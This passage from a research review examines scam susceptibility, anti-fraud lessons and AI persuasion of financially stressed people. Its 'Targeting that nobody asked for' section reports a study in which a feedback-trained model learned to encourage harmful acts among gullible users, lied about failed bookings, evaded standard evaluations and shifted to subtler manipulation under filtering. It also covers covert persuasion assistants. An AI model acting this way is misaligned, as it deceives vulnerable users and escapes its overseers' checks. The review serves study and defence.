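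Research does not yet support a reliable profile of the typical victim. *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* (Hanoch, Wood and colleagues, 2026), a review of fraud research, describes the psychological research on why some people are more susceptible as "just emerging". In a commentary on the review, Jacob Stanley and David Smith argue that researchers should stop relying on "static profiles" of people at risk and study scams as they unfold, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *To Fight Fraud, Psychological Scientists Issue a Call to Arms*. Differences between types of scam support their argument, since the fragile people who were more likely to lose money to a promised opportunity were less likely to respond to a threat.

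### Seeing wealth as a contest

Beliefs about how people get rich might also explain why some offers appeal more to certain people. The FINRA Foundation (2021) developed this idea from interviews with 17 people whom scammers had targeted, ten of whom had lost money. It proposed that "mental frames", or habitual ways of seeing the world, affect how people respond to a scam. One frame, "opportunity", concerns where wealth comes from. People seemed more at risk if they thought wealth came from random chances, or that one person could gain only if another lost (a *zero-sum* view).

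DeLiema and colleagues tested the idea in a survey of 3,087 Americans, published in 2025. They divided people into quarters by how strongly they held a zero-sum view. In the quarter with the weakest zero-sum view, 14 percent had lost money to a scam in the past year, compared with 25 percent in the quarter with the strongest. After the researchers adjusted for race, age, gender and income, the figures were 14 and 21 percent. The risk was therefore associated with seeing wealth as a contest, not with believing that opportunities are open to everyone.

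Reported losses were also more common among the quarter of people who most strongly believed the world was unfair, at 21 percent after adjustment compared with 14 percent in each of the other quarters. The researchers had predicted that people who thought the world was just would lose more because they would be too trusting. They suggest that people who think in absolutes may explain away warning signs because they prefer simple answers to uncertain ones.

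The results also resemble the link between relative deprivation and gambling. A person who thinks others have taken their share may see a secret trading program as a chance to win it back. But the survey combined eight kinds of scam, including false debts and government impostors, so it doesn't show that zero-sum beliefs matter more for offers of wealth than for other scams. The analysis also adjusted for income but not savings or debt. If people under financial stress are more likely to hold zero-sum beliefs, those beliefs may partly reflect that stress.

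Being cheated could produce these beliefs, since someone who has just lost money to a fraudster has good reason to think the world is unfair and that one person's gain is another's loss. DeLiema and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but still propose that fraud education encourage more flexible thinking. There is stronger evidence for telling people how particular scams work, although it also comes from a survey, not an experiment.

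## Telling scams from genuine messages: an experiment in Kenya

People who have already heard of a scam lose money to it less often. They may have learned to recognise it, or they may have become suspicious of every message. We can't tell which from figures on losses, because someone who ignores every message also loses nothing to fraud. A useful test therefore has to include genuine messages as well as scams. *Can you spot a scam?* (Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test in Kenya, where almost every adult has a phone and uses it for payments.

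### Twelve text messages

The researchers collected texts that were circulating in Kenya in 2020 and 2021, mostly from Twitter and from a Facebook group where people discuss fraud. Common scams offered a loan, an investment or a prize in return for a payment, or claimed that the sender had transferred money by mistake and wanted it back. The researchers picked twelve texts that research assistants had disagreed about or felt unsure how to classify. Eight were scams, and four were genuine messages from banks and phone companies.

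One thousand members of an online consumer panel saw the texts in two sets of six, each with four scams and two genuine messages. They said whether each text was a scam and how confident they were. Between the sets, a randomly chosen half spent about a minute reading tips that Kenyan banks and phone companies often give, such as watching for spelling mistakes, unknown senders, shortened links and requests for a PIN. Half of the participants, chosen in a separate random draw, earned 10 shillings (about 9 US cents) for each correct answer.

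Before the tips, people classified 71 percent of the messages correctly (74 percent of the scams and 66 percent of the genuine messages). This was only slightly better than the 67 percent they would have scored by calling every message a scam. Participants were still confident, rating their certainty at 4.23 out of 5 on average.

In the second set, people who received neither tips nor payment recognised 69 percent of the scams and 71 percent of the genuine messages. The tips raised the share of scams recognised by 8 percentage points and lowered the share of genuine messages recognised by 9. With tips alone, overall accuracy rose by only 2 points, which could easily be chance. With both tips and payment, it rose by 3 points, a borderline result. These gains depend on the mix of messages. If half had been genuine, tips alone would have slightly reduced overall accuracy.

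Payment alone made no difference in the first set, so a lack of effort probably doesn't explain the mistakes. But 9 cents is far less than a real scam costs, and both kinds of mistake reduced the payment equally.

### Warier or more discerning

Signal detection theory separately measures how well a person can distinguish scams from genuine messages and how readily they call any message a scam. A *hit* is a scam that the person calls a scam, and a *false alarm* is a genuine message that they call a scam.

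We can assume that every message makes Ben suspicious to some degree. Scams make him more suspicious on average, but a clumsy text from his bank may make him more suspicious than a polished scam. He calls a message a scam when his suspicion passes a threshold. If he lowers the threshold, he will catch more scams but also reject more genuine messages, without getting better at telling them apart.

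The measure of how well he tells them apart is *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"). It is the distance between the average suspicion that scams arouse and the average suspicion that genuine messages arouse, in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means that he can't tell them apart at all. The usual formula assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of message:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

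Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1.

Suppose that Ben catches 70 percent of scams and wrongly rejects 30 percent of genuine messages. After a lesson on fraud, he catches 80 percent of scams but rejects 42 percent of genuine messages. These numbers are invented, but the Kenyan results turn out to be very similar:

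| | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: before the lesson | 70% | 30% | 1.05 |
| Invented: after the lesson | 80% | 42% | 1.04 |
| Invented: after a lesson that improves discernment | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
| Kenya: no tips | 69% | 29% | 1.05 |
| Kenya: tips, no payment | 77% | 38% | 1.04 |

The lesson made Ben warier but no more discerning, and the tips seem to have had the same effect on the Kenyans. Their d′ is calculated from group averages because six messages are too few to give a reliable value for each person. Given the margin of error, their true d′ could have risen or fallen by about 0.2. A rise of that size would increase accuracy by about 3 percentage points for someone with no bias towards either answer.

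Becoming warier can still be worthwhile, as Kubilay and colleagues point out, if ignoring genuine messages does little harm. Suppose that 10 of every 100 messages Ben receives are scams. The lesson in the invented example helps him catch one more scam but makes him reject about 11 more genuine messages. He is better off overall if missing a scam harms him more than about 11 times as much as rejecting a genuine message. That is likely if the genuine messages are adverts from his phone company, but less so if one of them is a job offer. If half of his messages were scams, the lesson would help him overall as long as missing a scam did more than 1.2 times as much harm as rejecting a genuine message.

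Wariness already has a downside in Kenya. Kubilay and colleagues cite a survey in which 71 percent of self-employed people said they limited their use of digital financial services because they worried about fraud.

### Genuine messages that look like scams

The tips warned about features found in seven of the eight scams, but also in two of the four genuine messages. People who had read the tips became worse at recognising those two messages as genuine, while the tips had no clear effect on the other two. So some of the false alarms came from people following the advice correctly.

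This complicates the idea that the tips simply lowered everyone's threshold. The tips also helped people catch the one scam that had none of the features, which supports that idea, but a single message is weak evidence.

People make similar mistakes with office emails. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) counted six features that people associate with phishing, including links, attachments and urgent language. Each additional feature in a genuine email reduced participants' odds of classifying it correctly by about 32 percent.

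Kubilay and colleagues were surprised to find urgent wording, capital letters and shortened links in official messages from banks and from Safaricom, which runs the mobile money service M-Pesa. If banks and phone companies stopped writing this way, the same tips might help people catch scams without making them reject genuine messages.

AI is likely to make some of the tips less useful. The Kenyan texts date from before the release of ChatGPT, so people almost certainly wrote them. Fraudsters can easily avoid spelling mistakes by using a language model, and people who rely on mistakes as a warning sign may find the clean text reassuring. Advice about requests for information such as a PIN should stay useful for longer than advice about how a message looks.

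### Income, experience and exposure

Participants with low incomes scored about 2 points higher on the task than others. The difference may be due to chance, but the estimate is precise enough to make it unlikely that they were more than a point or two worse. This is evidence against the view that poorer people lose money because they are bad at recognising scams. But Ben might recognise a doubtful offer and accept it anyway because he needs the income. The test also combined promises of money with other scams, and none of its genuine messages was a job or investment offer.

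Women scored 3 points lower than men, and people who used few kinds of digital financial services scored 3 points lower than those who used many. Three points is about a fifth of a message out of six. Lower scores may not lead to more losses. According to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, the World Bank's 2025 Global Findex survey found that women overall were no more likely than men to receive scam attempts or to send money in response.

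The tips appeared to improve accuracy only among people with post-secondary education and those who used at least five kinds of digital financial services. Kubilay and colleagues analysed each group separately, which gives weaker evidence of a difference between groups than testing for one directly. If the pattern is real, an ordinary awareness campaign would help the people who already do better and widen the gap.

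Inexperience may also protect people, because fraudsters reach inexperienced users less often. In a representative survey of Kenyans who use digital finance, 68 percent of those with tertiary education reported a scam attempt in the previous six months, compared with 50 percent of those with at most secondary education. If those figures reflect real exposure, contacted people in the less educated group would have to fall for scams 36 percent more often for both groups to have the same share of victims. Another survey that Kubilay and colleagues cite found that advanced users of digital services had lost more than twice as much to fraud over three years as basic users. So inexperience could lower exposure but raise susceptibility, and total losses could rise or fall as a result.

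But Kubilay and colleagues suggest that less educated people may fail to recognise some scams or be less willing to mention them. Advanced users may also lose more simply because they move more money through their phones.

The Global Findex measured exposure and payment separately. In Ghana, about 8 percent of mobile phone users had received a scam call or text and sent money, while 32 percent had received one and sent nothing, so about one in five of those who noticed an attempt paid. The same figures for poor and rich people, or for new and experienced users, would help researchers separate exposure from susceptibility.

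### Lessons with and without practice

The Kenyan tips took about a minute, so a longer lesson might work better. In *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud*, Byrne, Putman and colleagues (2024) tested this with 780 people in Zaria, Nigeria, most of whom owned small businesses. One group received a general warning, another also learned seven signs of fraud, and a third learned the same signs with examples, in a session of up to 25 minutes. A control group received no lesson. Everyone then judged 20 invented scenarios, half of them fraudulent.

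None of the lessons improved overall accuracy. The most intensive lesson lowered correct recognition of genuine scenarios by about 5 points, a borderline result, and its 3-point improvement in detecting fraud could be due to chance. This resembles the Kenyan pattern, but the effects were too small for an experiment of this size to measure well.

People who took the lessons in Nigeria became more confident in their judgments but not more accurate. The Kenyan tips also raised confidence. Byrne and colleagues warn that false confidence could make people careless. It may also have benefits, because participants said they trusted digital financial services more and were more likely to use banks in future.

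Bird and Mazer (2026) report much better results from practice in *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud*. Their trial involved 27,162 mobile money users in Uganda. Some played an audio game on an ordinary phone, pressing keys to decide how a couple with a small business should respond to a false company representative, a prize that was too good to be true or a call asking for a PIN. Players decided under time pressure, then heard what happened next. The game taught them to stop and check through a trusted channel before acting.

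Six to nine months later, people who had received the training were losing 20 percent less money to fraud. Text-message reminders without the game had no detectable effect on a combined measure of people's knowledge, attitudes and habits. The share of people who saved through mobile money rose by 2.9 percentage points and the share who used it for credit rose by 2.3, so the game doesn't seem to have worked by frightening people away from their phones. These results are more consistent with improved discernment than with general distrust, but only a test with both genuine and false messages could measure d′. Bird and Mazer helped to launch the game they were testing, so an independent trial would be useful.

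Feedback may explain why practice works better. In Kenya, nobody learned which of the first six messages they had misjudged. An experiment in Pakistan, reported in *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions* (2021), supports this explanation. A general video lesson had no significant effect on how well people with little digital experience identified false news, but adding feedback on each person's own past responses to false news improved identification by 0.14 standard deviations.

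### Voices, images and video made with AI

There is little direct evidence on how first-time digital users judge AI-made scams, and much of the related research concerns false news. *Understanding the Impact of Digital Literacy on Misinformation in Pakistan* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2026) describes an experiment in which people with low digital literacy judged true and false news presented as audio deepfakes. The project page gives the design but no accuracy figures. *Countering Deepfake Misinformation Among Low Digital Literacy Populations* (Ali, Qazi and Raza, 2023) is a registered trial of four kinds of lesson with 2,800 people in Lahore, but the registry still lists no results.

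Interviews suggest that some people lack more basic knowledge. In *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026), a charity worker who had travelled around the country said that most people did not know deepfakes could exist. Another participant had seen upsetting images but did not know of any tools for checking them, and said she did not always have "the head space" to check. Jiang, Batino and Vashistha found that most of the 36 Indian social media users they studied were unaware of digitally manipulated videos. People who have never heard of deepfakes have less reason to doubt that a video of a billionaire recommending an investment is real.

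Learning that deepfakes exist may instead lead people to dismiss genuine recordings. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, suggests that people with little experience of AI may do this because they overestimate what it can do. In signal detection terms, inexperience would then lead some people to accept almost everything and others to reject almost everything, and a group average could hide both mistakes.

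The evidence from general audiences is clearer. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) compared how well people recognised fake audio with the results of a 2021 study. People detected almost the same share of fakes (71.2 percent, down from 72.9) but correctly recognised less of the genuine speech (64.1 percent, down from 72.7). This lowers d′ from about 1.21 to 0.92, so people had become worse at telling fake from genuine speech, as well as warier. More realistic fakes could explain both changes. Listeners would have missed more fakes if they had kept the same threshold for calling a recording fake, but they seem to have compensated by trusting all recordings less.

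People who rated their computer skills at the highest level scored somewhat better than everyone else, by about 4 points, while age and native language made little difference. In *Is this real?*, people with more internet skills were also better at distinguishing deepfake videos from real ones. First-time users would probably do worse on such tests, but we can't tell how much worse from a 4-point difference between self-rated experts and other internet users.

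Lessons about AI-made content don't always increase distrust. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), short lessons helped Americans identify deepfake images without reducing their trust in real ones. But the participants were used to seeing images online. Sohail, Hassan and colleagues (2025), who worked with 41 poor adults, note in *Towards Misinformation Resilience in Pakistan* that efforts to counter misinformation in poorer countries have often had limited success, particularly in marginalised communities.

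People can verify a recording as well as judge how it sounds or looks. In *Evaluating AI-Enabled deception vulnerability amongst Sub-Saharan-Africa migrants*, those who made an effort to verify suspicious messages had much lower vulnerability scores. Calling a relative back on a known number works even if the cloned voice is perfect. It helps less when a stranger offers an investment, because the recipient may have no trusted person to call.

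### People missing from an online panel

Even the "less experienced" Kenyans in Kubilay and colleagues' study already used some digital services. About 99 percent of the participants had internet access and used social media on their phones, 96 percent had recently used digital financial services and 73 percent had post-secondary education. Half lived in cities, compared with 31 percent of all Kenyans. The study therefore compares people who use many digital services with people who use a few, and it can't show how someone who had just got their first phone would respond to a scam.

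Many people don't have a phone to themselves. In *Hold the Phone*, Barboni, Bhatacharya and colleagues (2026) studied a programme in the Indian state of Chhattisgarh that gave more than 2 million rural women free smartphones in 2018. For many of the women surveyed, it was the first phone they had owned. More than 98 percent of the women interviewed after the handout said they had received one, but within weeks about 40 percent no longer said they owned a smartphone. Men's use of smartphone functions such as WhatsApp and mobile internet rose more than women's.

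Social rules also affect who reads messages. Before the handout, only 22 percent of the men thought it appropriate for a married woman to use a phone whenever she wanted or without supervision. A woman whose husband restricts her phone use may hear about an offer from him, or need his agreement before replying. An experiment in which she judges messages alone could overstate or understate her risk, depending on whether he is more cautious than she is.

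Language and literacy also affect people's exposure to scams and their ability to spot them. The World Bank's *Global Findex 2025 figure list* notes that women in South Asia are less likely than men to be able to read text messages in the Latin alphabet. Someone who can't read a text can't spot its spelling mistakes, but may still respond to a phone call or voice message. Scams that use AI-generated speech in local languages could reach these people, so their low exposure to text scams may not protect them for long.

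Researchers can reach such people if they recruit outside online panels. *Measuring susceptibility to misinformation in lower income populations* (2024), from the American social science organisation SSRC, describes a project that measured susceptibility to false news among more than 20,000 rural residents of Chhattisgarh. An equivalent study of income offers would need to record who owns the phone, who answers it and who decides about money, because an offer written for the registered owner of a shared phone may persuade somebody else.

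## Does personalising AI messages make them more persuasive?

Most studies of personalised AI messages measure how much more persuasive personalisation makes them. They assume that the intended person reads the messages, which isn't guaranteed when people share a phone. Personalisation matters for Ben if a system that knows about his unpaid rent can persuade him more easily than one that doesn't. Researchers have mostly studied its effect in politics, and have hardly looked at whether it would differ for Ann.

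### Three ways to fit a message to a reader

The simplest way to personalise a message is to use what the reader has said. If Ben fills in a form saying he needs $300 by Friday, a language model can write him an advert promising $300 by Friday.

A system can also guess a person's circumstances from what they do online. If Ben has been searching for payday loans, it may infer that he is short of money and show him an advert about quick income instead of one about retirement. The guess could be wrong, since he might have been searching on behalf of his sister.

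A chatbot can also adapt during a conversation. Ben might ask what happens to his deposit if he changes his mind, and the chatbot can answer that worry. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot pressed people for money without any specific cause. One participant agreed to pay and explained, "The model says I can be refunded if it doesn't work out".

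These methods overlap in practice. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) describes a framework by Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who study marketing and psychology. The framework sorts research by how a system gathers personal information, what kind it gathers, how it turns this into a message and how it delivers it. Teeny points out that people often confide in chatbots, and that a chatbot could prompt them to reveal more. Ben might tell a chatbot things about his rent that he would never tell an advertiser.

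### How much a profile adds

In 2024, Matz and colleagues found that AI messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive. According to Kellogg Insight, research generally finds that personalised messages do better than generic ones.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest trial, found a much smaller gain. The researchers had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with British adults, and collected 76,977 responses. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation: putting the participant's opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, training models on conversations that included personal details, and having a second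 model use such details to choose the most promising reply.

Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95 percent interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no version added more than 1 point. Simply telling the model to be persuasive moved opinions 8.34 points further than in the control group, so personalisation increased the effect by only about a twentieth. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with the simple instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimate that each extra factual claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion, which makes the gain from personalisation about the same as that associated with one and a half extra claims.

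*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, reports a smaller and less conclusive experiment before Poland's 2025 presidential election. AI models argued for one of the two main candidates. On a 100-point scale of preference between the candidates, people who heard the case for one ended up 9.9 points away from those who heard the case for the other. Without personalisation the gap was 1.6 points smaller, but the interval runs from 6.0 points smaller to 2.9 points larger. So personalisation might have supplied more than half of the effect, or weakened it. Requiring the models to avoid facts and evidence had a much clearer effect, shrinking the gap by 7.7 points (3.7 to 11.8).

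*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) can't resolve the conflict, because only one of the 12 comparisons it pooled used personalised messages. On average, it found almost no difference between how persuasive AI and people were (*g* = 0.02, interval −0.05 to 0.09), but the results varied widely between studies. When the researchers considered the model, topic and format together, conversations did better than single messages, although 12 comparisons are too few to make this reliable.

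### Why the results differ

Teeny and Matz's last category, delivery, suggests one explanation. A chatbot without a profile of Ben can still respond to what he types, whereas an advert written for everyone contains nothing about him. In the 2025 trial, conversations moved opinions 41 to 52 percent more than a 200-word message from the same model. Some of that advantage may come from adapting to the person, though a conversation also has room for more facts. The trial therefore measured how much a profile adds to a chatbot that already adapts, and a profile could add more to a single advert.

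The measured effect of personalising also depends on the comparison message. Suppose researchers show anxious people two adverts, one written for anxious people and one written for carefree people. The difference in persuasion will include any drop caused by the mismatched advert, so it will be larger than the difference between a fitted advert and a good general one.

A third explanation is that personalising a message helps only if people differ in which messages persuade them. The invented figures below show how many extra people in 100 would pay after seeing each advert, for an audience that is half worried about money and half financially secure.

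| Advert | Worried readers | Secure readers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| About overdue bills | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| About early retirement | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Whichever suits the reader | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Full of figures about returns | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Choosing between the first two adverts for each reader adds 2 points. But the advert full of figures works best on everyone, so a seller who has that advert gains nothing from knowing who is worried. Political messages full of facts may also work best on everyone, which would explain why profiles added so little in the 2025 trial.

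People may differ more in how they respond to offers of money than to political arguments. In Herskowitz's experiment in Kampala, a reminder of something the men wanted to buy had a much larger effect on those who struggled to save. A seller who could identify such men could target the reminder at them. The 2025 trial is strong evidence that a political profile adds little to the persuasiveness of a political argument. However, its profiles included education, age and political views but not income, savings or debts, so it did not test whether a financial profile helps to sell a financial offer.

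A small average effect is also consistent with a large effect on a few people. If personalisation moved 2 people in 100 by 21.5 points and had no effect on the rest, the average would be 0.43 points. Nothing suggests that this happened in the trial, but the average alone can't rule it out.

### Persuasion by volume of information

AI can be very persuasive without a detailed profile of the person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did (3.1 to 6.1).

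The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed. It then made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. This fits the 2025 finding that information matters most.

It also helps explain why the meta-analysis found AI and people equally persuasive. Seven of its 12 comparisons used single messages, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are now very old. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models with 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign adverts, though some models did better than others.

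The information doesn't have to be true to persuade. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the persuader had lied (r = 0.05), and true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. In the 2025 trial, a model told to make up information was no more persuasive than one told to use facts, so lying isn't an advantage in itself. But someone selling a trading program that doesn't exist has no true results to quote, and a language model can invent years of monthly returns in seconds, which could persuade both Ann and Ben.

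### From opinions to payments

AI's effects on political opinions are a poor guide to its effects on decisions about money. Changing an opinion costs nothing, whereas Ben has to find $400. He might accept an offer he doubts because he needs income, or turn down one he believes because he doesn't have the cash. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on actions were uncorrelated.

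Their last experiment used real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat. A conversation with a professional canvasser, from a firm that had raised money for the same charity, increased it by 6.6 pence.

This shows that AI can affect what people do with money, but giving away part of a small bonus is very different from paying for a promised income. Someone with an overdue bill may be less willing than others to donate and more willing to try a scheme that promises cash. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 participants chose an e-book using a search engine or a chatbot, without knowing that a fifth of the books were sponsored. The stakes were low here too, since a poor choice of e-book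 would not cause someone to miss a rent payment.

The effects of AI persuasion fade over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision to donate. This fading limits AI's influence on an election months away, but it offers little protection against fraud, because the victim may pay within minutes of the conversation.

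### Hidden persuasion in everyday chats

In all these experiments, researchers set up the persuasive conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for an opportunity to persuade. They built an assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. Participants who already used AI could give it a summary of their preferences from their usual chatbot, and everyone used the new assistant for four weeks before the experiment began.

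For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It raised the subject only when the conversation allowed. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (0.00 to 0.07). Another group had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments would have changed about 1 vote in 100 and the open conversation 21 in 100.

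Part of the reason is that the assistant rarely had an opening to mention basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the participants assigned to this version never saw a mention. Velez and colleagues estimate that the arguments also had little effect on people who did see them, about 0.07 standard deviations, perhaps because the remarks were short. Their median length was 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version.

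These results are less reassuring about money than about elections. Everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5 percent of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3 percent for immigration, so an assistant that secretly promoted loans or income schemes would have more chances to do so than one that promoted a view on immigration. The researchers also had to arrange long, focused conversations, whereas someone who asks how to make $400 by Friday has already started one. People under financial stress may ask such questions more often than others, which would increase their exposure even if they were no easier to persuade.

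Participants were slightly more likely to feel that the persuasive version was biased, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that losing users would discourage a large company from trying this. A fraudster who needs only one payment from each person would have little reason to worry about that.

### Effects by income, education and experience

Few of these experiments show whether AI persuades some groups more than others. Lin and colleagues searched for such differences using a causal forest, a machine-learning method that looks for characteristics associated with larger or smaller effects. They gave it 19 characteristics in Canada and 18 in Poland, including income and education. Trust in AI was the most important in Canada, where people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. Age was the most important in Poland, where older people were harder to persuade.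 Income and education didn't come first in either country, but this ranking doesn't show how much the effect differed between rich and poor people. The researchers did this exploratory search after seeing the main results.

Fan and colleagues found no link between education and being persuaded, in a study that combined the request for money with a charity appeal and a hotel recommendation. Each further level of education multiplied the odds of being persuaded by 1.02 (interval 0.83 to 1.25). Over three levels, that interval allows anything from a 43 percent fall in the odds to a near doubling. The result for experience with AI was similar (0.98, interval 0.77 to 1.25). With only 274 participants, the study could easily have missed an important difference.

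In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 characteristics of participants changed AI's advantage over human persuaders, and only two clearly did. The advantage was larger among people who initially agreed less with the position, and among those who knew less about the issue (7.0 points compared with 5.4). The main article describes the other characteristics only as demographic, political and psychological. Even a test by income might not show whether poorer people are easier to persuade, because if both AI and humans persuaded them more easily, AI's advantage could be the same for everyone.

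In the study of hidden persuasion, the effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who trusted the assistant and 0.021 among those who didn't, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

The few tests of income and education are weak and show no clear difference. None of the main articles reports a test of savings, debt or an unexpected bill. People with little digital experience are mostly missing from the research. Hölbling and colleagues note that every study in their meta-analysis recruited participants from online panels, whose members must be comfortable enough with computers to take surveys for money.

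Even a large sample may not be enough to show whether personalisation affects poorer and richer people differently. In the 2025 trial, the gain from personalisation had a margin of error of about 0.2 points. If researchers split the participants into two equal groups, one poorer and one richer, the margin of error on the difference between their gains would be about 0.4 points, as large as the average gain.

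### Targeting that nobody asked for

A system can learn to treat vulnerable people differently without being instructed to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to win approval from simulated users. Another model played the users and rated the replies. Over several rounds, training made highly rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

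In one setting the model acted as a counsellor to people who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most of the simulated users gave good ratings to sound advice. A small group, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot, gave good ratings when it encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when this group made up only 2 percent of users, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while still giving everyone else sound advice.

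Suppose that 98 of every 100 users approve of sound advice and 2 approve only of encouragement. A model that always gives sound advice gets 98 approvals, and one that always encourages people gets 2. A model that can tell the two groups apart can get all 100, so training rewards it for using any clue that separates them, even a subtle one. Williams and colleagues got the same result when the descriptions didn't say that the users in the second group were gullible.

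A budgeting assistant could learn something similar if a few users in debt thanked it for supporting a plan to borrow and invest. It might then start encouraging such plans when users mention overdue rent. Averages across users are also most misleading when a model targets only a few of them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target 2 percent of users.

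The obvious remedies worked only partly. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data made little difference, even when they were three quarters of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. For example, where the assistant had learned to lie about failed travel bookings, the filter stopped the lies, but the assistant began to talk users out of booking instead.

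The study's main weakness is that all its users were simulated. The researchers decided how the gullible users would respond, and real people might not reward bad advice so consistently. The main experiments also used a small model, although the problem appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In the 2025 trial, which tested real people, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 possible replies. This made two open models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. It also made a small model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so a fraudster wouldn't need an expensive system. Giving the predictor personal details added less than 1 point. Perhaps the same replies worked best for nearly everyone, unlike in the simulation, where the two groups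 wanted opposite things.

A dishonest seller would probably reward a model for payments instead of approval or changed opinions. If the reward depended on the number of deposits, the model would learn to concentrate on whoever gave in most easily. If it depended on the total amount, the model would put more effort into people with savings like Ann's. By choosing the reward, the seller could therefore determine who is targeted without meaning to.

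### Warnings and lessons about AI

A short warning can make AI less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested telling some participants that developers or users can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. Participants then discussed politics with a model that was trying to change their minds. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced how much participants' opinions changed by 48 percent (37 to 60). Also telling them which side the model would argue for made no clear difference.

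The warning's effect may be smaller than "about half". The researchers also pooled the results in points instead of percentages. By that measure, the warning reduced the change by about 2 points, roughly a quarter of the average 8.4-point change without it. The two methods probably give different weight to the topics, and the 8.4 figure is very uncertain (0.5 to 16.3).

A warning's effect seems to depend on its content. Fan and colleagues note that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't reliably reduce its influence. Such a label only identifies the source of the message, while Orchinik and Rand's warning gave people a reason to doubt the motives behind it. People who saw the warning didn't trust AI significantly less in general.

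Fan and colleagues tested a longer lesson, in which participants spent about 15 minutes acting as a language model in training, predicting words and choosing between answers. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. Each participant then talked to one of three chatbots: one asked for a charity donation, one asked for money without a good reason, and one recommended a hotel. All three used participants' personal details, so the study doesn't show how much personalisation added to their persuasiveness.

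The lesson reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42 percent, but the interval runs from 4 to 65 percent. Without the lesson, 32 percent of people agreed to pay the chatbot that had no good reason to ask for money. If the average reduction applied to that chatbot too, the figure would fall to about 22 percent. Participants knew they wouldn't lose any money, so these rates may be higher or lower than in a real fraud.

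Like the anti-scam tips in Kenya, the lesson may have made people warier without making them better judges. Those who had the lesson were less likely to agree to the charity's request as well as the suspicious one, although the differences for individual chatbots were not reliable. But they also thought the hotel chatbot was more truthful, which doesn't suggest general distrust. Orchinik and Rand's experiments can't settle this, because their political topics had reasonable arguments on both sides and no equivalent of a fake investment.

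Neither study's main results show whether poorer or less educated people got less protection. Fan and colleagues adjusted for education and experience with AI, but this only accounts for how easily each group was persuaded overall. They would have to compare the lesson's effect between groups to find out whom it helps. The Kenyan tips appeared to help only people with more education or digital experience, so lessons about AI may not help everyone equally.

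Someone selling a fake trading program also won't show customers a warning. Ben would have to get it from his phone, messaging app or bank before the conversation led him to start counting on the money.

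## Experiments in which AI steers financial choices

Some experiments come closer to Ben's decision than the political trials did, because in them an AI model advised people about investments or purchases while secretly favouring one option. For ethical reasons, participants could not lose their own savings, so the experiments are better evidence of how far a chatbot can steer a financial choice than of the harm that would follow.

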